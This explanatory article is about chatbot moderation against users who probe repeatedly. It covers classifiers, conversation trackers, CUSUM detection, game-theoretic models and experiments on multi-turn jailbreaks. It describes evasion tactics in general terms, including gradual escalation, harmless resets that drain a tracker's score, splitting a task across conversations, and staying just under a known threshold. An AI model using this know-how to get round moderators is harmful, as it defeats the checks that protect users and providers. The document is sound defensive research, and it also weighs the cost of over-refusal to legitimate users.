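# Adaptive users who probe chatbots repeatedly, and how moderators can respond

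## How chat moderation works and what repeated probing is

Companies that offer AI chatbots to the public decide which requests the chatbots should answer, and chat moderation enforces those decisions. Providers typically disallow requests for help with weapons, malicious software or fraud. A moderator is whatever determines how the chatbot handles a message. It can be the language model's own training, a separate program that classifies text, a fixed rule, a human reviewer, or a combination of these.

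Some users respond to a refusal by rewording the request, returning to it after talking about something else, or opening a new conversation. An adaptive adversary is a user who seeks disallowed content and chooses each message based on earlier replies. Repeated probing is the resulting pattern of many attempts at one disallowed goal, each informed by the results of earlier ones. It usually combines escalation, a series of requests that each come closer to the goal, with resets, in which the user returns to harmless requests, changes the topic or starts a new conversation before escalating again. Gradual escalation across turns (a turn is one user message and the reply to it) became a named research problem in 2024, when most filters judged single messages. Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*, still described the available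 moderators as largely ineffective against it.

### Where moderation happens

The innermost layer is the model itself, which developers train to decline certain requests. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes tuning Claude models to turn down harmful requests while still discussing subjects such as self-harm with care. The model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including earlier refusals, but it keeps no tally of them and ordinarily has no access to the user's other conversations. Providers are working on how well models use the context they do have. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, OpenAI reports results from its own measurements. They show safer responses than the previous model gave when the risk comes from the broader context and no single request is explicit, along with fewer unnecessary refusals.

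Classifiers, which are smaller programs that run alongside the model, score text for signs of disallowed content. An input classifier reads the user's message and an output classifier reads the reply. Each can miss disallowed content, since a reply can look harmless until one reads the request it answers. An exchange classifier reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at Anthropic in which people tried to break both arrangements. They found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against separate input and output classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against an exchange classifier, or roughly half the rate. The comparison is rough because the second rate is based on only two vulnerabilities and the two systems guarded different models, but one would expect a classifier to do better when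 it has more to read. A fourth kind, the activation probe, reads the model's internal numerical states as it writes and needs almost no extra computation. The same team uses a probe to screen all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more computation, so a false alarm from the probe leads to some extra computation but not a refusal.

When a classifier flags a problem, Anthropic can add instructions to the model's prompt mid-conversation to steer the reply instead of refusing. It says it stops the model from answering altogether only in a narrow set of cases.

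Conversation-level monitors keep an explicit record of the conversation. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) proposes one that follows how far the conversation has drifted from its opening purpose, how much sensitive information it has accumulated, and whether the model's refusals are becoming rarer. A monitor like this, which updates a risk score after every turn, is a tracker. *NEXUS* (2026), a safety system for AI agents that use software tools, keeps a much simpler record of the sensitive items already exposed, the permissions already granted, the running cost, and the number of repeated unsafe attempts. In a set of test sessions, its rules caught none of the 95 critical unsafe turns without this record and all 95 with it, and raised no alarm on 25 legitimate sessions when using it. Because the sessions were composed for the test, the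 perfect score is little evidence of how the system would perform on live traffic, but the failure without the record shows that the rules had lacked the information they needed.

At the outermost layer, the account, the provider looks for patterns over days or weeks and can warn, restrict or expel a user. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries to find conduct that breaks the rules only in aggregate. On Azure, Microsoft considers how often harmful content appears in a customer's prompts and completions, and how severe it is. Staff may then review the flagged material, and Microsoft emails the customer once they have confirmed abuse above a threshold. The customer is often a business with its own users, whom the provider cannot tell apart unless the business passes on some identifier. To detect abusive individuals, Microsoft relies on user information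 that customers send with their requests. Anthropic makes such identifiers optional, asks businesses to scramble them cryptographically for privacy, and advises businesses to warn, slow down or suspend repeat violators themselves.

Large providers use these layers together. In its September 2026 account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, OpenAI lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats. It also says it has worked on handling context from across conversations.

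### One conversation, with and without a record

A stateless moderator judges each message on its own, while a stateful moderator also uses a record of earlier messages, decisions or accounts. For example, suppose a user wants something disallowed, and the moderator refuses high-risk requests and allows the rest. The risk levels below describe the wording of each message by itself.

| Turn | Request | Information without a record | Information with a record |
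|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low risk | A low-risk message | The opening subject |
| 2 | Low risk, same subject | A low-risk message | Two messages on one subject |
| 3 | Medium risk, same subject | A medium-risk message | A rise in risk |
| 4 | High risk; the moderator refuses | A high-risk message | A steady rise that ends in a refusal |
| 5 | Medium risk, a rephrasing of turn 4 | A medium-risk message | A close match to the request just refused |
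| 6 | Low risk, change of topic | A low-risk message | A refusal, a rephrasing, then a new topic |
| 7 | Low risk, new topic | A low-risk message | The same history, one turn older |
| 8 | Medium risk, back to the first subject | A medium-risk message | A second approach to the refused subject |
| 9 | High risk; the moderator refuses | A high-risk message, to all appearances the first | A second refusal for the same goal |
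| 10 | Medium risk, in a new conversation | A medium-risk message | Nothing, unless the record spans conversations |

Turn 5 is where the two part company. The wording is milder, so the stateless moderator lets it through and the adversary may get in two steps what the moderator denied in one. The stateful moderator can compare the message with turn 4 and has a choice: refuse again, ask what the user is after, or answer the harmless part. (A policy that meets most doubtful requests with a refusal, and seldom with a question, a partial answer or a safe alternative, is refusal-heavy.)

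Neither moderator would object to turns 6 and 7, but these turns raise the question of how long a record should count. If the risk score fades quickly, two turns of small talk erase most of what turns 3 to 5 established. If it never fades, the earlier refusal counts against a user who has honestly moved on until the conversation ends. By turn 9 both moderators refuse, but only the one that keeps a record has grounds for treating the request differently from a clumsy first question. The user then opens a new conversation, where a record limited to the previous one is no help.

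### Turn, session and cross-session

That last step depends on how much the moderator can see. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of attacks that unfold over several turns, distinguishes three scopes of observation. At turn level, the moderator inspects the current message, the reply, or their immediate context. At session level, it inspects the full history of one conversation. At cross-session level, it links several conversations and analyses them together.

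An openly disallowed request, such as turn 4 or turn 9, is visible at the narrowest scope. Escalation, rephrasing after a refusal and the detour through another topic are relations between turns, so they appear only at session level. Mishra and colleagues define this gap formally. Let *g* be a risk score computed from one turn alone, with alarm threshold τ, and let *G* be a score computed from the turn and everything before it, with threshold θ. A conversation accumulates risk under their definition if it breaks the policy as a whole, every turn stays below the first threshold (max *g* < τ), and the score with history reaches the second at some point (max *G* ≥ θ). The schematic conversation doesn't meet this definition because two of its turns are openly high-risk; a more patient user would leave those out. The definition also requires only that some suitable *G* exist. A score that flagged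 every conversation would qualify, so the definition can't be used to estimate how many harmless conversations a real monitor would flag.

The new conversation at turn 10 becomes visible only at the third scope, as does any plan that spreads a task over several conversations from the start. *Magnet* (2026) identifies this as the main failure of current misuse detection, because when each conversation holds one innocent-looking piece of a task, a monitor can't find the harmful goal in any single conversation. It proposes recording what a user has progressively got the system to produce, and leaving out the user's intentions. Any such record requires linkage, which is the service's ability to tell that requests from different conversations or accounts come from one person. New accounts and missing identifiers can prevent linkage.

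A moderator with a wider scope can still act before the last turn. Li and colleagues point out that a monitor can revise its assessment with each linked turn and trigger a review as soon as the evidence passes a set level.

### The same moves among ordinary users

Ordinary users also make every move in the table. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort user messages from WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. New requests, including changes of topic and thorough reformulations, made up 40.40% of the messages. Another 26.51% were new attempts at the same request with some feedback or clarification, and 4.77% repeated a request with nothing added. After the fifth turn, new attempts with feedback made up 83.15% of user messages. A rule that treated rewording as suspect would therefore most affect people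 in long conversations who were trying to get a usable answer.

*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports less retrying in more recent data. It covers 2,155 conversations between 1,058 recruited participants and 20 models, including some of the leading models of early 2026. Messages that extended or deepened the previous task made up 57.0%, completely new requests 12.5%, and re-attempts or revisions 2.9%. Better models may have made retrying rare, which would make it a more informative signal, but the two studies use different categories. A message that adds a clarification might count as a re-attempt in the first and as an extension in the second. The participants also worked on tasks of their own choosing for ten minutes at a time while researchers recorded them, and people are probably less likely to press a chatbot on something it has declined in that setting.

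These overall shares do not isolate what legitimate users do after a refusal, which matters more here. *Useless but Safe?* (2026), a benchmark of how well chatbots recover their usefulness once the user's purpose becomes clearer, assumes that a benign user may well turn to a related topic. One of its simulated users drops the refused question and asks a related one that serves the same innocent purpose. In the record, this would look like turn 6.

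Ignoring conversation history does not help ordinary users, because their messages often make little sense alone. In *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, Tannenbaum (2026) examined 8,133 real conversations from a commercial collection and a public one, using keyword rules to detect stated requirements such as a budget, a location or a correction. In 50.3% of the commercial conversations and 44.8% of the public ones, the last message left out at least one kind of requirement that the user had stated earlier. For example, a shopper who ends with "Which one is better?" may have given a budget several messages before. The study did not test moderation, but it implies that a moderator that reads only the last message can miss context showing that a request is innocent as easily as context showing that it is harmful.

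### Measuring success, delay and false alarms

Evaluations of moderators first report the attack success rate, the share of disallowed goals that an adversary achieves within a stated number of attempts. The number of attempts must be reported with the rate. An adversary who pursues ten goals, tries each ten times and succeeds once on each has a success rate of 10% per attempt and 100% per goal. Kuo and colleagues define the rate as successful attacks divided by total attempts, and they count a success only when a grading model gives the reply the worst score on a ten-point scale. By this strict standard, three automated multi-turn methods averaged 83.3% against GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, with no separate moderator.

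Time to detection is the number of turns before the moderator raises a flag, counted from the start of the conversation or from the point where the harmful aim first shows. It matters because the moderator cannot take back an answer the user has already received. In the schematic conversation, a flag at turn 9 comes after the user has received replies at turns 5 and 8. Lowering the alarm threshold leads to earlier flags but more false alarms.

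The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate messages, or of legitimate conversations, that the moderator wrongly flags or blocks. Even a low rate matters when attackers are rare. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's current system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real traffic, while the previous version had added refusals on 0.38%. Suppose that 100 of a million messages come from adaptive adversaries and that the moderator catches 90 of them. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it also flags about 500 of the 999,900 legitimate messages, so only 90 of 590 flags, or 15%, are correct. At 0.38%, there are about 3,800 false alarms and 2.3% of flags are correct. At 1%, fewer than 1% of flags are correct. The attacker share and catch rate are assumptions, and the paper gives the 0.05% as the share of all traffic flagged, which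 would raise the first result to 18%. Either way, most flags fall on legitimate users. This is a strong reason not to respond to a flag with a drastic measure such as a lock-out, which refuses everything in a conversation after a set number of refusals.

Whether a false-alarm rate is measured per message or per conversation matters as much as the rate itself. If errors were independent, a moderator that wrongly flags 0.05% of messages would wrongly flag about 0.5% of ten-turn conversations, and one that wrongly flags 1% of messages would wrongly flag nearly 10% of them. Real errors probably cluster. For example, a nurse who asks about overdoses all week will keep setting off the same classifier. Clustering would mean that the moderator wrongly flags fewer conversations than the independent calculation implies, but flags the same people repeatedly. If it keeps a record of past flags, their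 false alarms add up.

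## Formal models: what retries gain and what memory costs

An adversary's success rate per goal can be far higher than the rate per attempt, and a short formula gives the size of the gap. Suppose that every attempt at a disallowed goal succeeds with the same probability *p*, whatever happened on the earlier ones. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

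1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* = 3% and *k* = 20, this comes to 46%, so a moderator that stops 97 attempts in 100 still lets through nearly half of the adversaries who try twenty times. The chance of at least one success passes 50% at 23 attempts and reaches 90% at 76. Halving *p* only roughly doubles the number of attempts an adversary needs. At *p* = 1.5%, an adversary succeeds within twenty attempts 26% of the time and within forty attempts 45% of the time. Anyone who automates the attempts can easily make the extra ones.

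### When one refusal predicts the next

These results assume that the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that 3% of requests always pass and the other 97% never do, as with a fixed keyword rule. The success rate on the first attempt is still 3%, so a test that sends each request once could not distinguish the two moderators. But sending the same request twenty times now leaves the success rate at 3%. Changing the request can still help. If each new version is a fresh draw from the same pool of requests, at least one of twenty versions passes 46% of the time, as before. Real rewordings resemble one another, so twenty of them help less than twenty fresh draws would. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) makes the related point that a success rate over many attempts means little unless the attempts differ.

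Language models usually fall between these extremes, because they choose their words partly at random and may answer a request they declined a minute earlier. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each request its own chance of success, θ. Across requests, θ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Repeated attempts at one request are still independent, but some requests are much easier than others. The table compares the three cases for an adversary who repeats one request, using illustrative parameters in the middle row.

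| Chance that a request passes | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% for every request | 3% | 46% | 99.8% |
| Varies by request, 3% on average (α = 0.3, β = 9.7) | 3% | 29% | 61% |
| 100% for 3% of requests, 0% for the rest | 3% | 3% | 3% |

In the middle row, the easy requests succeed early and the hard ones remain. The share that has not yet succeeded after *k* attempts eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/*k*ᵅ. For α = 0.3, this means it halves with every tenfold increase in attempts. For a given average chance, any variation between requests lowers the success rate of plain repetition, so the simple formula gives an upper limit for an adversary who only repeats.

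Feng and colleagues tested their model on 159 harmful requests, with three automated attack methods, two target models and two automatic graders. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 and missed by 1.66 percentage points on average. Putting each request's observed rate into the simple formula missed by 12.04 points, nearly always by predicting too low a rate. For example, a request with a true 0.5% chance of success per attempt shows no success in 100 attempts about 61% of the time. The formula then predicts that it will never succeed, although 1,000 attempts would produce at least one success 99% of the time. The experiment also showed that a single-attempt rate can rank attacks wrongly, since one method trailed another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

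The targets were Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, small models from 2024 and 2025 with no separate moderator, so the measured rates are weak evidence about current services. The Beta curve also fitted poorly in three of the twelve combinations, in some cases because too many requests had a chance close to 0 or 1. More important here, the attempts ran in parallel, so none of the simulated adversaries adapted.

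If adaptation changes the chance of success from one attempt to the next, the success rate over *k* attempts becomes 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₖ). An adversary who learns from refusals raises the later terms, and a moderator that keeps a record can lower them. If *p* starts at 3% and the moderator's growing caution halves it after every refusal, the adversary's total chance of success stays below 6%, however many attempts follow. This is the simplest argument for stateful moderation, but it holds only while the record lasts. If the adversary makes one attempt in each of twenty new conversations and the moderator can't link them, the total chance returns to 46%.

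### The cumulative-sum test

A tracker needs a rule for adding up evidence, and industrial quality control worked on the same problem long before chatbots. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, describe how Shewhart's early control charts compared each measurement with fixed limits and ignored the past, much as a stateless moderator does. Small lasting faults could go unnoticed for a long time. In 1954 Page proposed keeping a running total instead, the cumulative-sum test or CUSUM:

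Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + evidence − baseline), starting from G₀ = 0.

At each turn, the tracker adds the new evidence of misuse to a running total and subtracts a baseline for ordinary behaviour. The total never falls below zero, so an adversary can't use a long harmless opening to offset later evidence of misuse. The tracker raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

In the classical theory, the evidence is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the observation after the change divided by its probability before. A message twice as likely to come from an adversary as from an ordinary user scores ln 2 (about +0.7), and a message half as likely scores −0.7. Ordinary behaviour therefore lowers the total on average, and no separate baseline is needed. Chat trackers have to approximate this with a classifier's risk score. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), for example, subtracts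 the average score of benign conversations. With the baseline exactly at that average, nothing pulls the total down in ordinary use, so it wanders and will sometimes cross the threshold. A somewhat higher baseline prevents this but makes mild escalation harder to detect.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. According to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a tribute to the statistician T. L. Lai, a threshold of ln γ guarantees an average of at least γ observations before a false alarm. A threshold of 5 thus guarantees an average of at least 148 turns. If each of an adversary's turns adds 1.5, the alarm comes on the fourth. Limiting false alarms to one per million turns requires a threshold of 13.8, which delays the alarm to the tenth turn. By statistical standards, six more turns is a small delay for nearly 7,000 times fewer false alarms. But in a chat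 the alarm may come too late, because the adversary has had nine replies by then. Weak signals take far longer to detect. In an example from Veeravalli and Banerjee, a related test needed about 500 observations to detect a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, and few conversations have 500 turns.

### What the optimality proof assumes

Among all rules with the same average time to a false alarm, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay in detecting a change. Under Lorden's criterion, the worst case covers every possible moment of change and every possible history before it. The proof assumes that the observations are independent, that the designer knows their distribution before and after the change, and that the change happens once and lasts.

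Statisticians have relaxed several of these assumptions. Messages in a conversation are not independent, but Lai showed that, under certain regularity conditions, CUSUM remains optimal for dependent observations in the limit of rare false alarms. For a designer who knows the distributions only roughly, *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) builds the test around the least favourable pair in a given range, so that no other pair in the range leads to a longer delay or more false alarms. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (2021) allows behaviour to keep shifting after the change, as it does in escalation. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential change detection revisited*, shows that Lorden's criterion covers changes whose timing depends on what came before, as when an adversary waits for an encouraging reply before escalating.

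An adversary who knows how the detector works is harder to catch. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) considers one who knows γ and behaves more like an ordinary user the larger γ is. The detection delay can then grow in proportion to γ, rather than with its logarithm as in the classical theory, which makes the detector useless. But for the delay to grow that fast, the evidence in each observation must shrink about as fast as γ grows, so the adversary can hardly deviate from normal at all. That may suit an attacker who gains a little from each of many small deviations, for example by slightly inflating traffic on a network. A chatbot user normally has to ask at some point for the thing the moderator would refuse, and disguising that request is hard. The closest a user can come is to split the task into innocent-looking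 pieces, the failure that *Magnet* describes.

Moustakides's model, like Lorden's, assumes that the process switches from normal to abnormal behaviour once and never goes back. Resets violate this assumption because an adversary can return to normal behaviour whenever that helps.

### A reset, with two kinds of memory

Take a threshold of 5 and a user who escalates for three turns, chats harmlessly for four, and escalates again in the same way. The net evidence (evidence minus baseline) is +1.2, +1.5 and +1.8 in each escalation and −1.5 in each harmless turn. The last column shows a slower tally, which keeps 90% of its value from turn to turn and adds only positive evidence:

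Hₜ = 0.9 Hₜ₋₁ + max(0, net evidence).

| Turn | Net evidence | CUSUM | Slow tally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | +1.5 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 3 | +1.8 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 4 | −1.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 6 | −1.5 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 7 | −1.5 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| 8 | +1.2 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 9 | +1.5 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| 10 | +1.8 | 4.5 | **6.1** |

CUSUM peaks at 4.5 and never raises an alarm, so the user could repeat the cycle all day. Without the harmless turns, CUSUM would have raised an alarm at turn 4, with a total of 5.7. The slow tally is still at 2.7 when the second escalation begins, and it crosses the threshold at turn 10.

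An adversary who pauses for three harmless turns can get a second escalation past CUSUM, while the slow tally requires a pause of twelve. The slow tally's longer memory does not prevent this evasion, but it makes each reset take about four times as many turns, provided that the adversary stays in the same conversation.

The slow tally can also mistake legitimate users for adversaries. A nurse checking doses, for example, might ask a sensitive question every other turn, with routine messages in between. The net evidence then alternates between +1.2 and −1.5. CUSUM never rises above 1.2, because each routine message cancels the evidence from the question before it. The slow tally climbs a little with every question and crosses 5 at turn 15, and from turn 21 it stays above 5 for as long as the pattern continues. Yet the average net evidence is negative, so the conversation as a whole looks innocent.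 The slow tally goes wrong here because it discards all evidence in the user's favour, which is also why it catches the adversary.

### Decay, topics and refusals

Raising the threshold of the slow tally to 6.4 avoids flagging the nurse, whose total can never exceed 6.32. But the adversary then completes a second escalation without an alarm and triggers one only in the third, at turn 17. Faster decay works better. If the tally keeps 80% of its value each turn and the threshold is 4, the adversary reaches 4.6 at turn 10 and triggers the alarm, while the nurse's total never exceeds 3.4. These settings fit two invented users, however, so the result is weak evidence for using them elsewhere. A nurse who asked five such questions in a row would cross both the new threshold and CUSUM's threshold of 5 on the fifth question. Choosing the rate of decay requires data on how legitimate users space their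 sensitive questions.

The moderator can also keep a separate tally for each topic, so that small talk about holidays doesn't lower the total for the refused subject. With one CUSUM per topic, the total is still 4.5 when the adversary in the table returns to the subject, and the alarm goes off at turn 8, two turns earlier than with the slow tally. The nurse's routine messages keep her total low if they concern the same subject as her questions. Otherwise nothing offsets the questions, and the fifth one, at turn 9, triggers the alarm. Separate tallies also require the moderator to recognise when two messages share a topic. An adversary who approaches one goal through three subjects may keep all three totals below the threshold, and a moderator that merges subjects too readily ends up with a single tally again.

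The moderator could also ignore risk scores and count refused requests. This count is easy to explain to users, and small talk does little to lower it, but it misses the patient adversary who never asks for anything the moderator refuses. Its value against other adversaries depends on whether the moderator can link conversations by the same user. A lock-out after three refusals limits the adversary from the start of this section to three attempts per conversation, which reduces the chance of success to 9%. If the moderator can't link conversations, seven of them bring the chance back to 47%.

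Mistaken refusals also count toward the lock-out. If the moderator has an independent 20% chance of wrongly refusing each of the nurse's questions, she has a 32% chance of at least three refusals in ten questions, which would lock her out.

### The moderator and the adversary as players

The models so far fix the adversary's behaviour in advance, whereas game theory lets each side respond to the other. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a course of action, and a follower observes it and chooses the best response. Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, make the defender the leader. The attacker sends a message, and the defender accepts it, rejects it, or redirects it by declining the request but offering something safer. The attacker then sees the reply and writes the next message. A successful attack gives the attacker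 a score of +1 and the defender −1, and any other ending gives both 0.

One solves such a game by backward induction, working back from the last round so that each choice takes the best later choices into account. In Han and Zhu's example, the defender loses at once by accepting a disguised harmful request, while rejecting it guarantees a payoff of 0. Redirecting the request avoids an immediate loss but continues the conversation, and the attacker can build on the safe reply with a follow-up that succeeds. A harmless reply can therefore leave the defender worse off two rounds later. The argument is sound, though limited, and it applies to any partial answer that gives an adversary material to work with.

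Yet the comparison favours rejection because rejection ends the game in the example, whereas real users try again. Han and Zhu address this elsewhere in their paper with a simulated attacker who searches through many prompts. A rejected prompt is a dead end, but the search can branch off from another point. Han and Zhu also measure how safe a rejection is by the average success rate of nearby variations on the rejected prompt. They call the safety fragile when that average is high. If it is no more than a small margin ε, the defender has reached what they call a local equilibrium, in which the attacker has little to gain from small changes.

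If an adversary rewords the request each time, this average replaces *p* in the retry formula, so the acceptable ε depends on the number of attempts. With ε = 1%, the chance that at least one of twenty independent variations succeeds is 18%. To keep that chance below 5%, ε has to be about 0.25%.

Their defence, the Purple Agent, runs the attacker's search itself. It stores prompts that succeeded, in reality or in simulation, and blocks new prompts that closely resemble them. Against the stronger of two simulated attackers, with 200 rounds per run and DeepSeek-V3 as the target, it cut the average number of successful attacks from 79.0 to 39.4. With 100 rounds, the same attacker's successes fell from 46.4 to 17.7 on DeepSeek-V3 but only from 33.8 to 27.2 on Llama-3.1-70B. Many variations therefore still succeed. Han and Zhu take the small number of blocks, about 19 in a 200-round run, as a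 sign that the defence would hardly affect ordinary use. But every message tested came from the simulated attacker, so the experiment could not measure false positives.

### What depends on the assumed payoffs

The game itself also leaves out legitimate users, so the defender is not penalized for refusing a message. A moderator that refused every message would therefore achieve the best possible payoff of 0.

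It is not difficult to add one. Let π be the share of adversaries among the people who send a certain doubtful request, and let *q* be the chance that an adversary succeeds later after a partial answer. Count a successful attack as a loss of 1, and let *s* be the benefit of a partial answer over a refusal for a legitimate user, in the same units. If a refusal ends the matter, the partial answer is the better policy when

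π*q* < (1 − π)*s*.

With π = 1% and *q* = 10%, a partial answer is better than refusal if *s* exceeds about 0.001, meaning it does a legitimate user more than a thousandth as much good as a successful attack does harm. With π = 50%, *s* must exceed 0.1. For help with a weapon that could kill thousands, no partial answer is likely to be worth a thousandth of the harm, so refusal is better even when adversaries are rare. For an insulting poem, a partial answer is better.

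If the adversary can try again after a refusal and succeeds with probability *r*, then *q* − *r* replaces *q*. If *r* is as large as *q*, refusing gives no protection and only burdens legitimate users. Finding out whether people get further after a refusal or after a partial answer requires experiments, because it can't be derived from the formal model.

### What depends on perfect information

Han and Zhu also assume perfect information, so both players see the whole history and the defender knows that the other player is an attacker. A real moderator sees the words but has to guess the user's purpose, and can use a tracker's total to do so. If the scores are true logarithms of probability ratios, a total of +5 over a whole conversation multiplies the odds that the user is an adversary by 148. If one user in 10,000 is an adversary, the probability that a flagged user is one is still only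 about 1.5%. By the inequality above, again with *q* = 10%, a partial answer remains the better reply whenever *s* exceeds roughly 0.0015. The case against locking users out after a flag therefore holds here too, except where the possible harm is severe.

The attacker needs to know how the defender will respond, and in practice he finds out by probing. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) criticizes classical models for assuming a fully informed leader, known payoffs and perfectly rational players. It proposes that the leader act on a belief about the follower and correct that belief as results come in. For attacks on chatbots, it also reverses the roles, so that the user leads by writing the prompt and the model follows.

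Both assignments are defensible because they describe different time scales. The user moves first within a conversation, but over weeks the provider moves first, since it sets thresholds and rules that users can then explore. On that longer scale, a policy should still work once adversaries understand it. CUSUM with a fixed threshold of 5 does not, because anyone who knows the threshold can stop at 4.5 and reset. A provider could draw a new threshold at random for each conversation, for example between 3 and 6. That would catch the same adversary in the first escalation half of the time, but it would also flag some legitimate users whose totals never reach 5.

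## Controlled experiments on escalation, topic change and retrying

An adversary who spreads an attempt over several turns has a longer conversation than one who makes a single request, can choose the order of the messages, and gets more chances to succeed. Most attack studies change all three factors together, so a provider can't tell from a high success rate which one to act on. If length is responsible, capping conversations would help. If order is responsible, the moderator has to follow the direction of a conversation. If the number of tries is responsible, the moderator has to count them, including those in separate conversations. Several experiments published in 2026 hold some of these factors fixed and vary the others.

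### Escalation and persistence at equal length

Li and colleagues tested 100 disallowed goals from a public test set on four models released in 2024. In the direct condition, an automated adversary asked for the goal once, outright. In the persistence condition, it repeated the request with slight rewording after each refusal, for up to ten turns in the same conversation. In the escalation condition, it also had up to ten turns, but it started with harmless, related subjects and moved towards the goal. GPT-4o graded the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a goal counted as achieved if any reply scored 4 or more.

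The last column of the table shows the success rate that ten independent attempts would have, calculated from the direct rate with the retry formula rather than measured.

| Model | Direct | Persistence | Escalation | Ten independent direct attempts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% | 72% |
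| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% | 40% |

Persistence added only 2 to 6 percentage points to the direct rate, while escalation added 39 to 62. Longer conversations and repeated requests alone therefore did little for this adversary. But besides ordering its turns differently, the escalation condition included harmless material that the persistence condition lacked, and a second language model wrote messages to bridge the gaps between steps. The experiment shows that the content of the earlier turns matters, but not how much of the gain comes from their order.

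It also leaves open a simpler explanation, that a multi-turn attempt works about as well as sending a single request many times. Persistence doesn't test this, because each refusal stays in the conversation and becomes part of the input for the next reply. The gap between the persistence column and the calculated one shows that these attempts are far from independent. For three of the four models, the calculated rate is within 4 points of the measured rate for escalation, so ten direct requests in ten new conversations might have done as well as one escalating conversation.

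They would probably have done worse, since the formula overstates how often plain repetition succeeds when requests differ in difficulty. But Li and colleagues did not test this condition, so their results don't rule out the explanation. The results do show that once a model refuses, it tends to keep refusing in that conversation.

### Rising, flat and shuffled schedules

A second experiment by Li and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of order. It used 50 target questions and seven small open models from 2023 and 2024. Before each target question, the adversary asked a fixed number of preparatory questions from a collection that labels each question with a level of malice. The level increased at every step in the rising schedule, stayed low in the flat schedule, and came in random order in the shuffled schedule.

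| Model | Rising | Flat | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13b | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

No schedule beat the rising one on any model, but another schedule tied with it on three models, and on ChatGLM and Qwen2 it beat the flat schedule by four and two questions out of 50, respectively. The rising schedule had a large lead over both alternatives only on Llama-3. The shuffled schedule had the lowest average, 60% against 77% for the flat one, but the whole difference came from the two Vicuna models. On the other five models, the shuffled schedule did slightly better than the flat one, 74% to 69%.

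The numbers also vary considerably between experiments. In a follow-up with four evenly spaced steps, which is close to the rising schedule, ChatGLM's rate was 96%, up from 74%, and Llama-3's was 68%, down from 82%. These shifts are as large as many of the differences between schedules. Order seems to matter for some models, but the results are too inconsistent to give a general estimate of how much.

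The follow-up compared seven escalation schedules that never decreased and reached the same final level in the same number of steps. Their average success rates ranged from 71% to 90%, and the best pace differed between models. A tracker tuned to one shape of escalation, such as a steady climb, would therefore miss others that work.

The shuffled schedule is the closest these experiments come to interrupted escalation, but it is only a rough approximation. A reset is deliberate and usually follows a refusal, whereas the shuffled schedule moves up and down at random, regardless of what the model does. Its low points are milder questions of the same kind, not small talk or a new topic. The result does suggest that breaking up a gradual escalation can reduce the chance of success, by 72 points on the Vicuna models and 34 on Llama-3, though by 6 or less on Mistral, Qwen2 and Gemma-2-9B. It doesn't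 test whether chatting about something else for four turns, then resuming the escalation where it left off, reduces an adversary's chance of success.

### Search budget and control policy

Measuring the effect of the number of tries requires a different kind of experiment, one that keeps the method the same and changes the budget. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a test bench built for this purpose. It divides an automated attack into an overall strategy, a component that writes messages, one that repairs messages after they fail, a judge that scores the replies, and a control policy. After each reply, the control policy decides whether to continue, retry, start over or stop. The bench separately limits how many exchanges the attack may use.

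Zhang and colleagues ran five published methods on 159 harmful goals and four models. Each method could use up to 50 exchanges per goal under a generous budget and ten under a tight one, which also allowed at most three retries per turn and no restarts. The table gives the results for GPT-5, the newest of the four. In the first two columns, each method's own judge decides what counts as a success, and in the last, three judges all have to agree.

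| Method | 50 exchanges, own judge | 10 exchanges, own judge | 10 exchanges, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual steering with one fixed strategy | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |
| Step-by-step progression with repeated backtracking | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Switching among several prepared approaches | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
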